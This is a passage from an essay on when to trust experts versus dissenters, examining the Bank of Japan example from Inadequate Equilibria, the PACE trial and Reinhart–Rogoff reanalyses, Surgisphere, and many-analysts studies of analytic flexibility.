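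The rewards for correct dissent depend heavily on whether the dissenter can prove the claim. Aaronson says that in theoretical computer science, even a total outsider can get credit for solving a well-defined problem, and needs no expensive equipment to do it. In epidemiology, a researcher who suspects that confounding explains a small risk can seldom prove it, and may spend years collecting data that colleagues still find inconclusive. The rewards are therefore probably weakest for small effects in observational studies, where outsiders are also least able to prove anything.

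Some reformers want to use prediction markets to assess scientific claims. In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will turn out to be true, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Alexander has proposed letting anyone post a theory, such as "grapes cure cancer", for others to bet on. The economist Robin Hanson has promoted prediction markets for decades, but in Overcoming Bias' *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* he is not optimistic about demand for this use, because he doubts that enough people care about making academic beliefs accurate.

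### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of knowing better than the experts concerns Japan's central bank, which he believed was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since an ageing population or heavy regulation might explain the country's slow growth. Yudkowsky had read criticism of the bank on economists' blogs, including Scott Sumner's, and found it convincing, though he had not worked out the theory himself. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could change the policy, so he saw no reason to assume the governors were right.

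In 2013 Haruhiko Kuroda, the new governor of the Bank of Japan, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP".

Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) compared the claim with official figures. Real GDP had been growing, not falling, before Kuroda arrived, except during the global recession of 2008 and 2009, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Unemployment didn't obviously change course either. The bank did not meet its 2% inflation target for any sustained period until 2022. The article Yudkowsky had cited in support contained no figures for real GDP.

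Barnett did not say that the old policy was right, and he did not strongly disagree with Sumner's general views. Sumner replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner thought the new policy had raised real GDP. He noted that share prices rose, unemployment fell well below its 2006 boom level, and growth held up although the working-age population was growing more slowly than before. But he thought Yudkowsky's figure of "trillions of dollars" was too high, partly because printing money doesn't raise output in the long run. Japan's economy was worth about $5 trillion a year, so even if the bank's mistake had reduced output by 4%, the loss would have taken ten years to reach $2 trillion.

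Other readers argued that the book's broader thesis survives because it rests on an argument about incentives, which the story of the bank only illustrated. Barnett mostly agreed and still accepted most of the book's main claims. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had presumably chosen a case in which he remembered being right, so the mistake is evidence about how often Yudkowsky knows better than experts.

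Barnett seems right about this. Yudkowsky may well have picked the right economist, but he was wrong about what happened next, which anyone could have looked up. His readers were slow to catch the error. In their reviews of the book, Alexander wrote that the Japanese economy "instantly improved", and Aaronson also treated the case as a success. Both are careful thinkers, but they seem to have taken the story from the book. More than five years passed before Barnett published his correction.

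The example is also less contrarian than it looks. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Nobel prize-winning economists had criticised the bank and that Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. He was rejecting an official position and siding with one group of experts against another. He thinks this takes far less work than making an original contribution, which he expects even a capable person to manage only once or twice in a lifetime, if at all.

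### Light therapy, and who should trust themselves

Yudkowsky's other main example is closer to medicine. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. A standard lightbox hadn't helped, but a winter trip to sunny Chile had. He found no study of much brighter indoor light, so he spent about $600 and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly disappeared the first winter and partly disappeared the second.

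A result from one patient, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that the treatment works for others, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. Trying it was still sensible, because the test was cheap and he could see the result. He had also found no sign that doctors had considered and rejected the idea, so he wasn't contradicting a consensus. Few epidemiological disputes are like this. For example, a parent who skips a vaccine can't learn from one healthy child whether the vaccine prevents a disease that affects one child in 20,000.

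Alexander liked the book's account of institutions but found its attack on modesty disappointing. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people accomplishing great things. Alexander replies that modesty is meant to prevent disasters. His father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a holiday time-share, but remembering that other buyers had regretted it stopped him. Alexander compares the book to an investment guide that tells readers to trust their own judgement and is suitable only for Warren Buffett.

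Yudkowsky says he was badly wrong to endorse the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, and that he lost money betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did. These cases show that someone who has thought hard about when to trust experts can still choose the wrong dissenter, though we can't calculate a success rate from them.

### Thinking for other people's benefit

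Independent thinking might be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the thinker more accurate. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, the philosopher Dellsén begins by asking why you should think for yourself when, on almost any public question, you could just ask someone at least as reliable as you are.

One argument for independent thinking is that you can understand something only by working it out yourself. Dellsén replies that a student can learn from a teacher how an epidemic's spread depends on the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, and see how it all fits together, without questioning whether the teacher is right. Another argument, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that independent thinking creates disagreement, which makes people look for more evidence. But a field can be evenly split when only two members think for themselves and everyone else follows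 one or the other. Disagreement can also waste effort. In the late nineteenth century, German vision researchers divided into followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering, and the two camps argued for decades while paying little attention to compromise theories.

Dellsén answers that experts' agreement is more informative to everyone else when they think for themselves. As with Goldman's disciples, the 97% consensus on climate change would mean little if most of the scientists had just believed a few powerful colleagues. If the 100 experts in the earlier example halved the correlation between their errors, they would be equivalent to about 17 independent experts instead of 9. The public would benefit, although an individual expert might be more accurate by deferring to colleagues. Lewis's distinction suggests how to avoid this loss of accuracy, because experts can publish their independent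 impressions and still privately believe the consensus.

Dellsén applies his argument only to people whom others consult as experts, and says that laypeople should defer. It therefore supports dissenting insiders much more than outsiders. It may partly extend to an outsider with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks a calculation that everyone in the field has taken on trust.

### Lessons from the replication crisis

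In the 2010s, researchers repeated many well-known psychology experiments and often failed to get the original results. Some rationalists concluded that a smart layperson with common sense and a few rules about study design could outperform tenured psychology professors.

Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested part of this idea in 2020. They described 27 published findings to 233 people without doctorates in psychology and asked which ones would replicate. People who read only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, and those who were also told the strength of the original evidence were right 67% of the time. If they were equally good at recognising true and false findings, their verdicts had likelihood ratios of about 1.4 for the first group and 2 for the second. In Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication*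 (2020), the researchers wrote that common sense is not always correct, but that lay disbelief can serve as a warning to collect more evidence.

The replication crisis is also stronger evidence about individual papers than about expert consensus. A journal can publish a surprising result that most of the field doubts, and psychologists ran most of the replications themselves. The lesson to distrust a single surprising study applies equally to a contrarian analysis, which is usually one too.

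An essay written for effective altruists in November 2025 recommends "disciplined iconoclasm", in which critics choose very few unpopular claims, research them thoroughly and submit them to academic journals and conferences, where people who disagree will examine them. The author accepts that experts are often wrong, but asks whether a critic can correct more errors than the field is already correcting, without introducing even more. The author also worries that people who have been right once or twice start to see mistakes everywhere.

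The essay also says that attempts to build something better outside existing institutions fail more than 99.9% of the time, but it gives no count to support this. Its advice is still good, although journals may reject a correct paper if they are part of the problem. Even then, a critic can publish the referees' objections and answer them, so that other readers can judge both.

### When the argument applies to epidemiology

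For Yudkowsky's argument to justify siding with a critic of epidemiologists, four things would have to be true:

1. Researchers, and not only officials, have a reason to favour the particular answer that the critic disputes. If only the officials do, the argument counts against the official position and leaves the expert consensus alone.
2. That reason affects most of the people who have studied the question, including those in other countries and those with different sources of money.
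3. Nobody with an interest in exposing the mistake has the means to do it and a good chance of being believed.
4. The reader can assess the disputed step, or has good grounds for trusting the critic on it. The critic's own rewards matter here, because an audience that enjoys attacks on experts will pay for false ones as well.

Köhler's attack on the nitrogen oxide research does badly on this list. Researchers who study pollution may gain from finding that it is harmful, so the first condition plausibly holds. But carmakers had a lot of money at stake and could afford to hire epidemiologists to look for an error that would invalidate the research. The public might have distrusted an industry study, but other researchers could have checked its calculations. Most viewers also had no way to judge how the gases affect people who are already ill.

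There is much more reason to trust Gelman's criticism of the Santa Clara survey. The Stanford team had good reason to publish quickly, other researchers had only had days to check its work, and readers could follow the central calculation about false positives themselves. Researchers also hadn't yet reached a consensus on how many people had been infected, so accepting his criticism meant doubting a single new study.

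## Outsiders who found errors in published studies

Gelman was right about the Santa Clara survey, but successful critics are the ones people remember. A reader deciding whether to trust the next critic would want to know the base rate, which is how often a published study's result changes when somebody reanalyses its data.

### How often a second analysis changes the result

In *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) searched the medical literature for articles that reanalysed patient records from a randomised trial to answer the original question. They found only 37, of which 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion about whom to treat.

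The 37 were not a random sample of trials, so they do not show that a third of all trials are wrong. Conger (2014) came close to saying that they do in *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, a Stanford University press release. John Ioannidis, the senior researcher on the project, told Conger that the high figure "may be partly an artifact", because journals have little interest in a reanalysis that reaches the same answer as the original.

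Selective publication could make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose researchers reanalyse 1,000 trials and overturn 50 of them, or 5%. If they publish 80% of the reversals but only 8% of the confirmations, the literature will contain 40 reversals and 76 confirmations. A count of the published articles would then put the reversal rate at 34% instead of 5%.

The 13 changed conclusions also don't look much like the work of hostile critics. Nine implied that doctors should treat more patients than the original article had suggested, and only one implied that they should treat fewer. In 32 of the 37 reanalyses, at least one author had also worked on the original trial. The other five had entirely independent authors, far too few to estimate outsiders' success rate.

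A better way to estimate the base rate is to choose the trials first and then try to reanalyse all of them. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, did this with 37 trials (the same number by coincidence) from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both require authors to share their data. Even so, only 19 teams supplied any data, and 17 of those supplied enough to work with. Of the teams that supplied none, nine never replied or stopped answering emails, six refused, and the rest were still discussing terms or wanted payment for preparing the files.

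Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced the main findings of 14 of the 17 trials. In two more, they found small discrepancies, including a mistake in one team's computer code, but reached the same conclusion. They couldn't reproduce the last one because its authors hadn't explained their method clearly enough.

Reanalysis did not change the conclusion of any of the 16 trials that could be checked. If reanalysis changed the conclusions of 35% of trials, the chance of finding no changes in 16 would be 0.65¹⁶, or about one in a thousand. But if the true rate were 17%, the chance would still be about one in 20, so 16 trials can't show that serious errors are rare. Teams that are confident in their results may also be more willing to share their data.

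The two projects measured different things, however. Naudet and colleagues repeated each analysis exactly as its authors had described it, using data the authors had already cleaned. Many of the reanalyses that Ebrahim's team collected used another statistical method or defined the outcome differently. A critic's claim that a trial team made a calculation error is therefore probably false in most cases. Critics have a better chance of being right when they say that another reasonable choice of analysis would have changed the answer, as studies with many analysts also suggest.

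Cleaned data can hide problems too. Study 329, a drug company's trial, presented the antidepressant paroxetine as safe and effective for adolescents. Researchers later reanalyzed the trial using the original case report forms and found that the drug didn't work and had serious side effects.

### The PACE trial

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME/CFS, causes disabling fatigue that exertion typically makes worse. Nobody knows the cause. The PACE trial, which British public bodies funded, tested treatments for it on 641 patients. All of them could see a specialist doctor. One group received nothing more, and the others also received one of three therapies:

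- cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which addressed patients' fears about activity and their beliefs about the illness
- graded exercise therapy (GET), in which patients gradually did more exercise
- adaptive pacing therapy, in which patients matched their activity to the energy they had

In 2011 the PACE trial investigators reported that cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy reduced fatigue and improved physical function more than pacing or medical care alone. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith et al., 2013) reported that 22% of patients had recovered after either therapy, compared with 7% after medical care alone.

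Some patients noticed that the protocol, or advance plan, that the investigators had published in 2007 defined recovery differently. In March 2014 one of them, Alem Matthees, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask Queen Mary University of London for some of the data (Eliot Smith, 2016, *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data*). The university refused. When the Information Commissioner, who enforces the act, ordered it to comply, it appealed to a tribunal.

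Queen Mary University of London argued that a determined person might be able to identify patients from the data. According to *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the tribunal thought this implausible because the data included no details such as gender or ethnicity, and an intruder would probably need help from a medical professional willing to break the law. In August 2016 the tribunal ruled for Matthees by two to one. The university said it had shared PACE data before, but only with researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement and settled their analysis plan in advance.

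Matthees then worked on the data with fellow patient Tom Kindlon and psychology researcher Carolyn Wilshire, according to *Do people really recover as a result of CBT and graded exercise?* (2016), an article on the website of the patient campaign #MEAction. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues later published a fuller analysis, *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018), which compares the two definitions of recovery. A patient had to meet all four criteria to count as recovered.

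| Criterion | Protocol (2007) | Recovery paper (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function, from 0 to 100 | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Fatigue | No more than 3 of 11 symptoms worse than before the illness | A total of no more than 18 out of 33 |
| Patient's rating of overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the trial's own entry definition |

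The change to the physical function criterion is the easiest to assess. Patients had to score 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could start at 65, worsen to 60 and still pass this part of the test for recovery, although they would also have to pass the other three.

White and colleagues said they based the new threshold on a survey of English adults, in which the average score was 84 and the standard deviation was 24. They counted anyone within one standard deviation of the average as normal, which gives a threshold of 84 − 24 = 60. They said the old threshold of 85 would have put about half of the working-age population outside the normal range.

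That would be roughly true if scores were spread evenly around the average, as people's heights are. But most healthy people score at or near 100, and a minority of old or ill people pull the average down. Wilshire and colleagues cite a sample that excluded elderly people and people with significant illnesses, and its median score was 100. They add that even a score of 85 would put a healthy person of working age in the bottom tenth. This argument seems right, and a reader can follow it without knowing anything about chronic fatigue.

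The definition made a large difference to the results.

| Treatment | Recovered, 2013 definition | Recovered, protocol definition |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 22% | 7% |
| GET | 22% | 4% |
| Medical care alone | 7% | 3% |

(The protocol figures count patients with missing data as not recovered. Leaving those patients out raises the two therapies' figures by one percentage point each.)

Under the protocol's definition, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

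### The investigators' reply

Three of the investigators, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They said that there is no agreed definition of recovery, that the protocol had set very high thresholds, and that they had chosen the revised thresholds before analysing the data. They preferred their own figures because these fitted earlier research and their clinical experience. They also pointed out that, even in the critics' analysis, patients who had CBT or GET recovered about twice as often as the rest.

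The investigators' preference for figures that match experience is a poor argument, because a trial can't test doctors' beliefs if the doctors adjust the definition until the results match those beliefs. The timing is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the investigators haven't said exactly when they changed the definition, and by 2013 they had already published each group's average fatigue and function scores.

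They have a better case on the trial's main outcome, improvement rather than recovery. The protocol had also defined improvement strictly, and in 2010 the investigators replaced that measure with average scores. They had already collected the data but say they had not yet looked at the outcomes. Two oversight committees approved the change. When Wilshire and colleagues applied the original definition, 20% of patients improved with CBT and 21% with GET, compared with 10% with medical care alone.

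Whether that difference counts as statistically significant depends on whether the threshold is corrected for multiple comparisons. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments worked equally well, was 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for GET. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant, but a team that makes many comparisons will sometimes get a low value by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons.

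Wilshire and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six, the number of comparisons in the protocol, and neither therapy met the resulting threshold of 0.008. A later plan had five comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.010, and GET just meets it. Sharpe and colleagues thought two comparisons appropriate, which gives 0.025, and both therapies meet that. The critics had the better claim to be following the protocol, but the choice of threshold doesn't change the size of the benefit, which was about one extra patient in ten reporting improvement.

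A more serious doubt is whether patients had really got better. They knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue and function. The CBT manual described the therapy to them as "a powerful and safe treatment". After a year, patients in the GET group could walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than those who had only medical care, but they were no fitter on a step test, and neither therapy reduced the time people lost from work. Sharpe and colleagues reply that before treatment, patients had found pacing about as credible as the other therapies, yet it did worse. This is reasonable evidence against a simple placebo effect, but it doesn't address the effect of what therapists told patients during treatment.

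### The later UK guideline

In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, recommended both therapies for people with mild or moderate illness. It reversed this advice in 2021 and now says that doctors should not offer programmes with fixed increases in exercise, such as GET, and should offer CBT only to help people manage symptoms and distress. NICE reviewed the guideline in January 2025 and found no new evidence that affected the recommendations.

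NICE had several reasons for its new guideline, and some had nothing to do with how the PACE investigators defined recovery. The guideline therefore did not by itself prove that the patients had been right about PACE, though campaigners could easily read it that way. According to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, NICE marked down trials that had not required patients to have post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after effort. Under GRADE this is indirectness, since some people in those trials might not have had the illness as NICE now defines it. NICE also gave less weight to outcomes that patients rated themselves, which was closer to the critics' complaint.

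Many specialists rejected the new guideline, and three clinicians left the committee before NICE published it. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* (White, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) accused NICE of departing from normal scientific standards. About 50 people wrote it, including several PACE investigators. They listed ten reviews published since 2007, all of which found some benefit from the therapies. They also objected that NICE had ignored PACE's results at one year and used only those at two and a half years, by which time many patients had received further therapy. On NICE's side, *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (Barry, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) defended the guideline as robust advice based on a thorough review.

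The NICE guideline is an official position, but it doesn't represent a settled expert consensus on this question. The patients' criticism of the recovery figures would be just as valid if NICE had kept its old advice.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They sorted data on 20 rich countries since 1946 by how much each government owed, and found that economic growth was much lower when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited that threshold to argue for spending cuts.

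Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class assignment and couldn't. He asked the authors for their spreadsheet, and Reinhart sent it. In April 2013 he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published their findings.

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, 2010 paper | Average growth, recalculated |
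|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30% to 60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60% to 90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

In the famous spreadsheet error, a formula that should have averaged 20 rows stopped after 15, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. But this mistake lowered the calculated average growth in the top category by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the difference came from missing years and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted the countries.

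Reinhart and Rogoff calculated each country's average growth in its high-debt years, then gave every country equal weight. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand had only one in their data, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Weighting these two countries equally gives an average of −2.6%, while weighting each year equally gives (19 × 2.4 − 7.6)/20, or 1.9%.

New Zealand had four other high-debt years, from 1946 to 1949, which the 2010 paper left out. Including them raises the country's average to 2.6%. Since New Zealand was one of seven countries in the top category, the omission lowered the category's average by about 1.5 points.

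Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once. They denied choosing years to suit their argument, and said they had not yet checked the early New Zealand figures when they wrote the paper. They defended weighting countries equally, saying it stopped a few countries with long spells of high debt from dominating the result. They also noted that their paper had given a median growth rate of 1.6% for the top debt category, which was much closer to Herndon's figure than their average was. Their later work on a longer period, they added, found growth about one percentage point lower when debt was high.

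Their point about weighting has some merit. Nineteen years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, because the same institutions and policies affect many of them. If growth in any two of Britain's years had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the 19 years would be equivalent to about four independent years under the formula for correlated experts. Britain would then deserve about four times New Zealand's weight, and average growth for the two would be roughly 0.4%. But one bad year in New Zealand should not count for a seventh of the answer.

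Herndon was training in economics and had two professors as co-authors, so he was hardly an outsider to the field. His case shows that a critic with little standing can correct famous researchers when the dispute is about a calculation, but it is weak evidence for trusting people from other fields.

### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. It reported that those who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had collected records from 671 hospitals around the world. Within days the World Health Organization suspended its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

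Readers soon noticed that the study counted more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April than the whole country had officially recorded. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter listing this and other problems, and journalists began asking hospitals whether they had ever worked with Surgisphere. When the company refused to let independent auditors see the data, the other authors withdrew the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data the same day.

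Most of these critics were doctors, statisticians and epidemiologists, so this was mainly a field correcting itself. The correction was unusually fast because the question was urgent and the discrepancy was easy to see. Checks for impossible or inconsistent numbers later exposed suspect trials of another drug, ivermectin.

### Why other people could check these critics

Matthees and Herndon each compared what the researchers had done with a fixed standard, so readers did not have to trust either critic's judgement about fatigue or public debt. Matthees used the PACE protocol, which the investigators had written before they had any results, and Herndon used the list of countries that the debt researchers said they had included. Surgisphere's critics had no access to the data, but they could compare the published figures with official death counts.

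Their opponents could also repeat the work. Soon after the tribunal's ruling, Queen Mary put its own calculation of PACE's improvement rates online, which matched the percentages Wilshire's team later published. Reinhart and Rogoff could open their spreadsheet and see the missing rows. When both sides accept the numbers, a lay reader doesn't have to judge whose arithmetic is right and can concentrate on the choices they still dispute.

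Köhler, however, didn't name a study, a wrong figure in it or the correct value when he attacked the nitrogen oxide research, so his opponents and viewers had nothing definite to check.

Access to the data is often the main obstacle. Matthees waited more than two years and had to fight a university's lawyers, while Herndon got the data by emailing a request. A critic who couldn't get the data may still be right, but the criticism is then a reason to ask for the data rather than a finding.

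### A flawed study and a false conclusion

Correcting an error in a study usually moves the odds back towards what they were before the study, as with the Santa Clara survey. Critics who find an error often go further and claim that the opposite of the study's conclusion is true. Suppose that earlier evidence puts the odds that a treatment works at 3 to 1, and a new trial, as published, has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds rise to 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. A critic then shows that, properly analysed, the trial has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The odds should then be 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. They would fall below 3 to 1 only if the corrected results were more likely to occur with a treatment that doesn't work than with one that does.

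In the PACE reanalysis, 7% of patients recovered with CBT and 3% with medical care, or about 11 people against 5 in groups of about 160. That is a relative risk of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 6.2. The reanalysis therefore refutes the claim that a fifth of patients recover, if recovery is defined as it was in the protocol. But the interval is too wide to show whether CBT does nothing for recovery or makes it several times as likely. Sharpe and colleagues are right that the critics did not show the therapies to be useless, but with numbers this small, the doubled rate is only weak evidence that CBT helps patients recover.

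Other trials also provide evidence on whether the therapies reduce fatigue, and the reviews that White and colleagues list mostly favour the therapies. But patients in those trials also knew which therapy they were having and rated their own symptoms, so the trials may share a bias that pooling their results would not remove. A modest benefit is still plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of reviews suggests.

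In the debt study, Herndon's correction removed the sudden collapse in growth at 90% that had made the paper so useful to politicians. It left a milder difference, with growth of 3.2% just below the threshold and 2.2% above it. Neither version shows that debt slows growth, because a weak economy also increases debt. The economist Arindrajit Dube used Herndon's data to show that high debt was more closely associated with slow growth in the years before it than in the years after, which suggests that much of the association comes from slow growth raising debt. This evidence bears on the conclusion itself, so Reinhart and Rogoff would have had to answer it even if their spreadsheet had contained no errors.

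There was no reason to believe any of Surgisphere's data, so after the retraction readers should have gone back to whatever they had thought of hydroxychloroquine before. Some of the drug's supporters instead treated the retraction as a vindication. On 5 June, the day after the retraction, the team running RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in British hospitals, announced that the drug didn't help. In their final results, 27% of patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who had usual care.

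## How much a result depends on who analyses the data

The PACE investigators and their critics worked from the same patients' records but got very different recovery rates because they defined recovery differently. Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible choices in an analysis that can change its result. These include how to define the outcome, whom to leave out, which other factors to adjust for and what kind of statistical model to use.

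Someone analysing the invented coffee study might have to decide whether to count only hospital-confirmed cases, whether to leave out people who gave up coffee, and whether to record how many cigarettes people smoked or only whether they smoked. Three two-way choices like these allow 2³, or 8, possible analyses, and ten allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A published article usually presents one analysis and perhaps a handful of variations.

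### Honest choices and deliberate searches

An honest analyst can get an unusual result just by making an unusual combination of choices. If 200 people each pick one of the 1,024 analyses at random, about ten of them will get a result in the most extreme 5%. Those results will be the most surprising and will probably attract the most readers.

Looking at the data before choosing an analysis makes this more likely. Gelman and Eric Loken describe a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Suppose most of the extra cases among coffee drinkers are in women. A researcher might sensibly decide to analyse women separately, but would have analysed men separately if most of the extra cases had been in men. The researcher has had at least two chances to find something but remembers running only one test.

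A motivated analyst can run many analyses and report the one that suits them. Suppose a defensible analysis supports a claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false (invented figures). If an analyst commits to one analysis in advance and it supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 6. Another analyst runs 20 and publishes if any of them supports the claim. That analyst will almost always succeed if the claim is true, and will succeed 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, although the two published articles might look identical. (This treats the 20 analyses as independent. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so a real search would succeed less often.)

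Researchers can rule out such a search by preregistering, which means publishing their analysis plan before they see the data. But two honest researchers may register different plans. To find out how much that matters, many researchers have to analyse the same data.

### Football referees and red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers. The teams worked separately at first, then commented on one another's methods before seeing one another's results.

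The organisers expressed every result as an odds ratio, here the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. Because red cards are rare, this is close to a relative risk. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine found no significant difference. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables.

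The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was, since 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.0 and 1.5. The highest estimate had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was almost uninformative. Three other teams' results are more worrying, because someone who read only one of their reports would have thought the answer was known almost exactly. Their intervals were 1.00 to 1.03, 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72. None of these teams allowed for the same players and referees appearing repeatedly in the data, which probably made their intervals much too narrow.

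Some of the disagreement came from a question about football rather than statistics. Ten teams had adjusted for a player's club or league. The data listed only each player's current club but included red cards from whole careers, and many players had changed clubs. One team leader found that this adjustment might explain why some teams saw no significant effect, and the analysts then debated whether it was defensible.

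Silberzahn and colleagues looked for what might explain the spread and found very little. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data had a correlation of only 0.14 with their results. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise had a median estimate of 1.39, against 1.30 for the rest, and disagreed among themselves about as much as the other teams did. Analyses that other teams rated highly gave much the same results as those they rated poorly. With only 29 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of any of these factors.

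### Immigration and support for social policy

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger experiment with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams used surveys from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They submitted their plans before running their models. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

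Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. With every team weighted equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams also stated 89 conclusions in words, with some teams giving separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

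The researchers' expertise, attitudes and beliefs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates. Adding the design choices that the organisers had catalogued still left 95.2% unexplained. Part of the reason is that much of the variation was among estimates from the same team, and a team's expertise can't explain why its own estimates differ. But when Breznau and colleagues looked only at differences between teams, they still couldn't explain 82.4% of the variation.

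Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had actually tested several hypotheses. They could choose between measures of immigration and among six survey questions, on subjects from housing to unemployment, so it would have been odd if all the results had agreed. He also noted that most estimates were close to zero, which matched an earlier published study. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than to find the best possible test.

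Engzell is probably right that a more precise question would have produced more agreement. But many contrarian claims are at least as vague as the original question. "Lockdowns did more harm than good" leaves an analyst free to choose the countries, the dates, the harms and what counts as a lockdown.

The same experiment has led to a dispute about political bias. Before they started, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, report that teams in favour of immigration got more positive estimates than teams against it, and that five design choices account for about two-thirds of the difference. They say the 2022 analysis missed this because it adjusted for design choices, and a researcher's politics would affect the estimate through those choices. Yerushalmy made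 a similar mistake when he compared babies of equal weight.

The evidence for bias is thin, however. The two groups' average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019 in standardised units, and the gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. Few teams opposed immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, found that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the claim of bias. With the error corrected, the association was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau have replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking*. So far, then, this experiment offers little support to critics who blame a consensus on researchers' politics.

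### Red meat, and following a written method

Epidemiologists have fewer experiments of this kind, but a single analyst can approximate one by running many defensible analyses and ordering the results from lowest to highest, a method called a specification curve. *Grilling the data* (2024), by a team that included Dena Zeraatkar of McMaster University, used one to study unprocessed red meat and the risk of death. The researchers collected the methods used in earlier observational studies, worked out the defensible combinations and ran 1,208 of them on data from an American health survey.

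They measured the effect as a hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time and can be read much like a relative risk. It ranged from 0.51, or about half the death rate, to 1.75, with a median of 0.94. In 64% of the analyses, people who ate more red meat had a lower death rate. Only 48 analyses (4%) gave a statistically significant result. Of those, 40 suggested that red meat lengthens life and eight suggested that it shortens it. Someone arguing either for or against red meat could therefore have found significant results to cite, using methods much like those in published studies.

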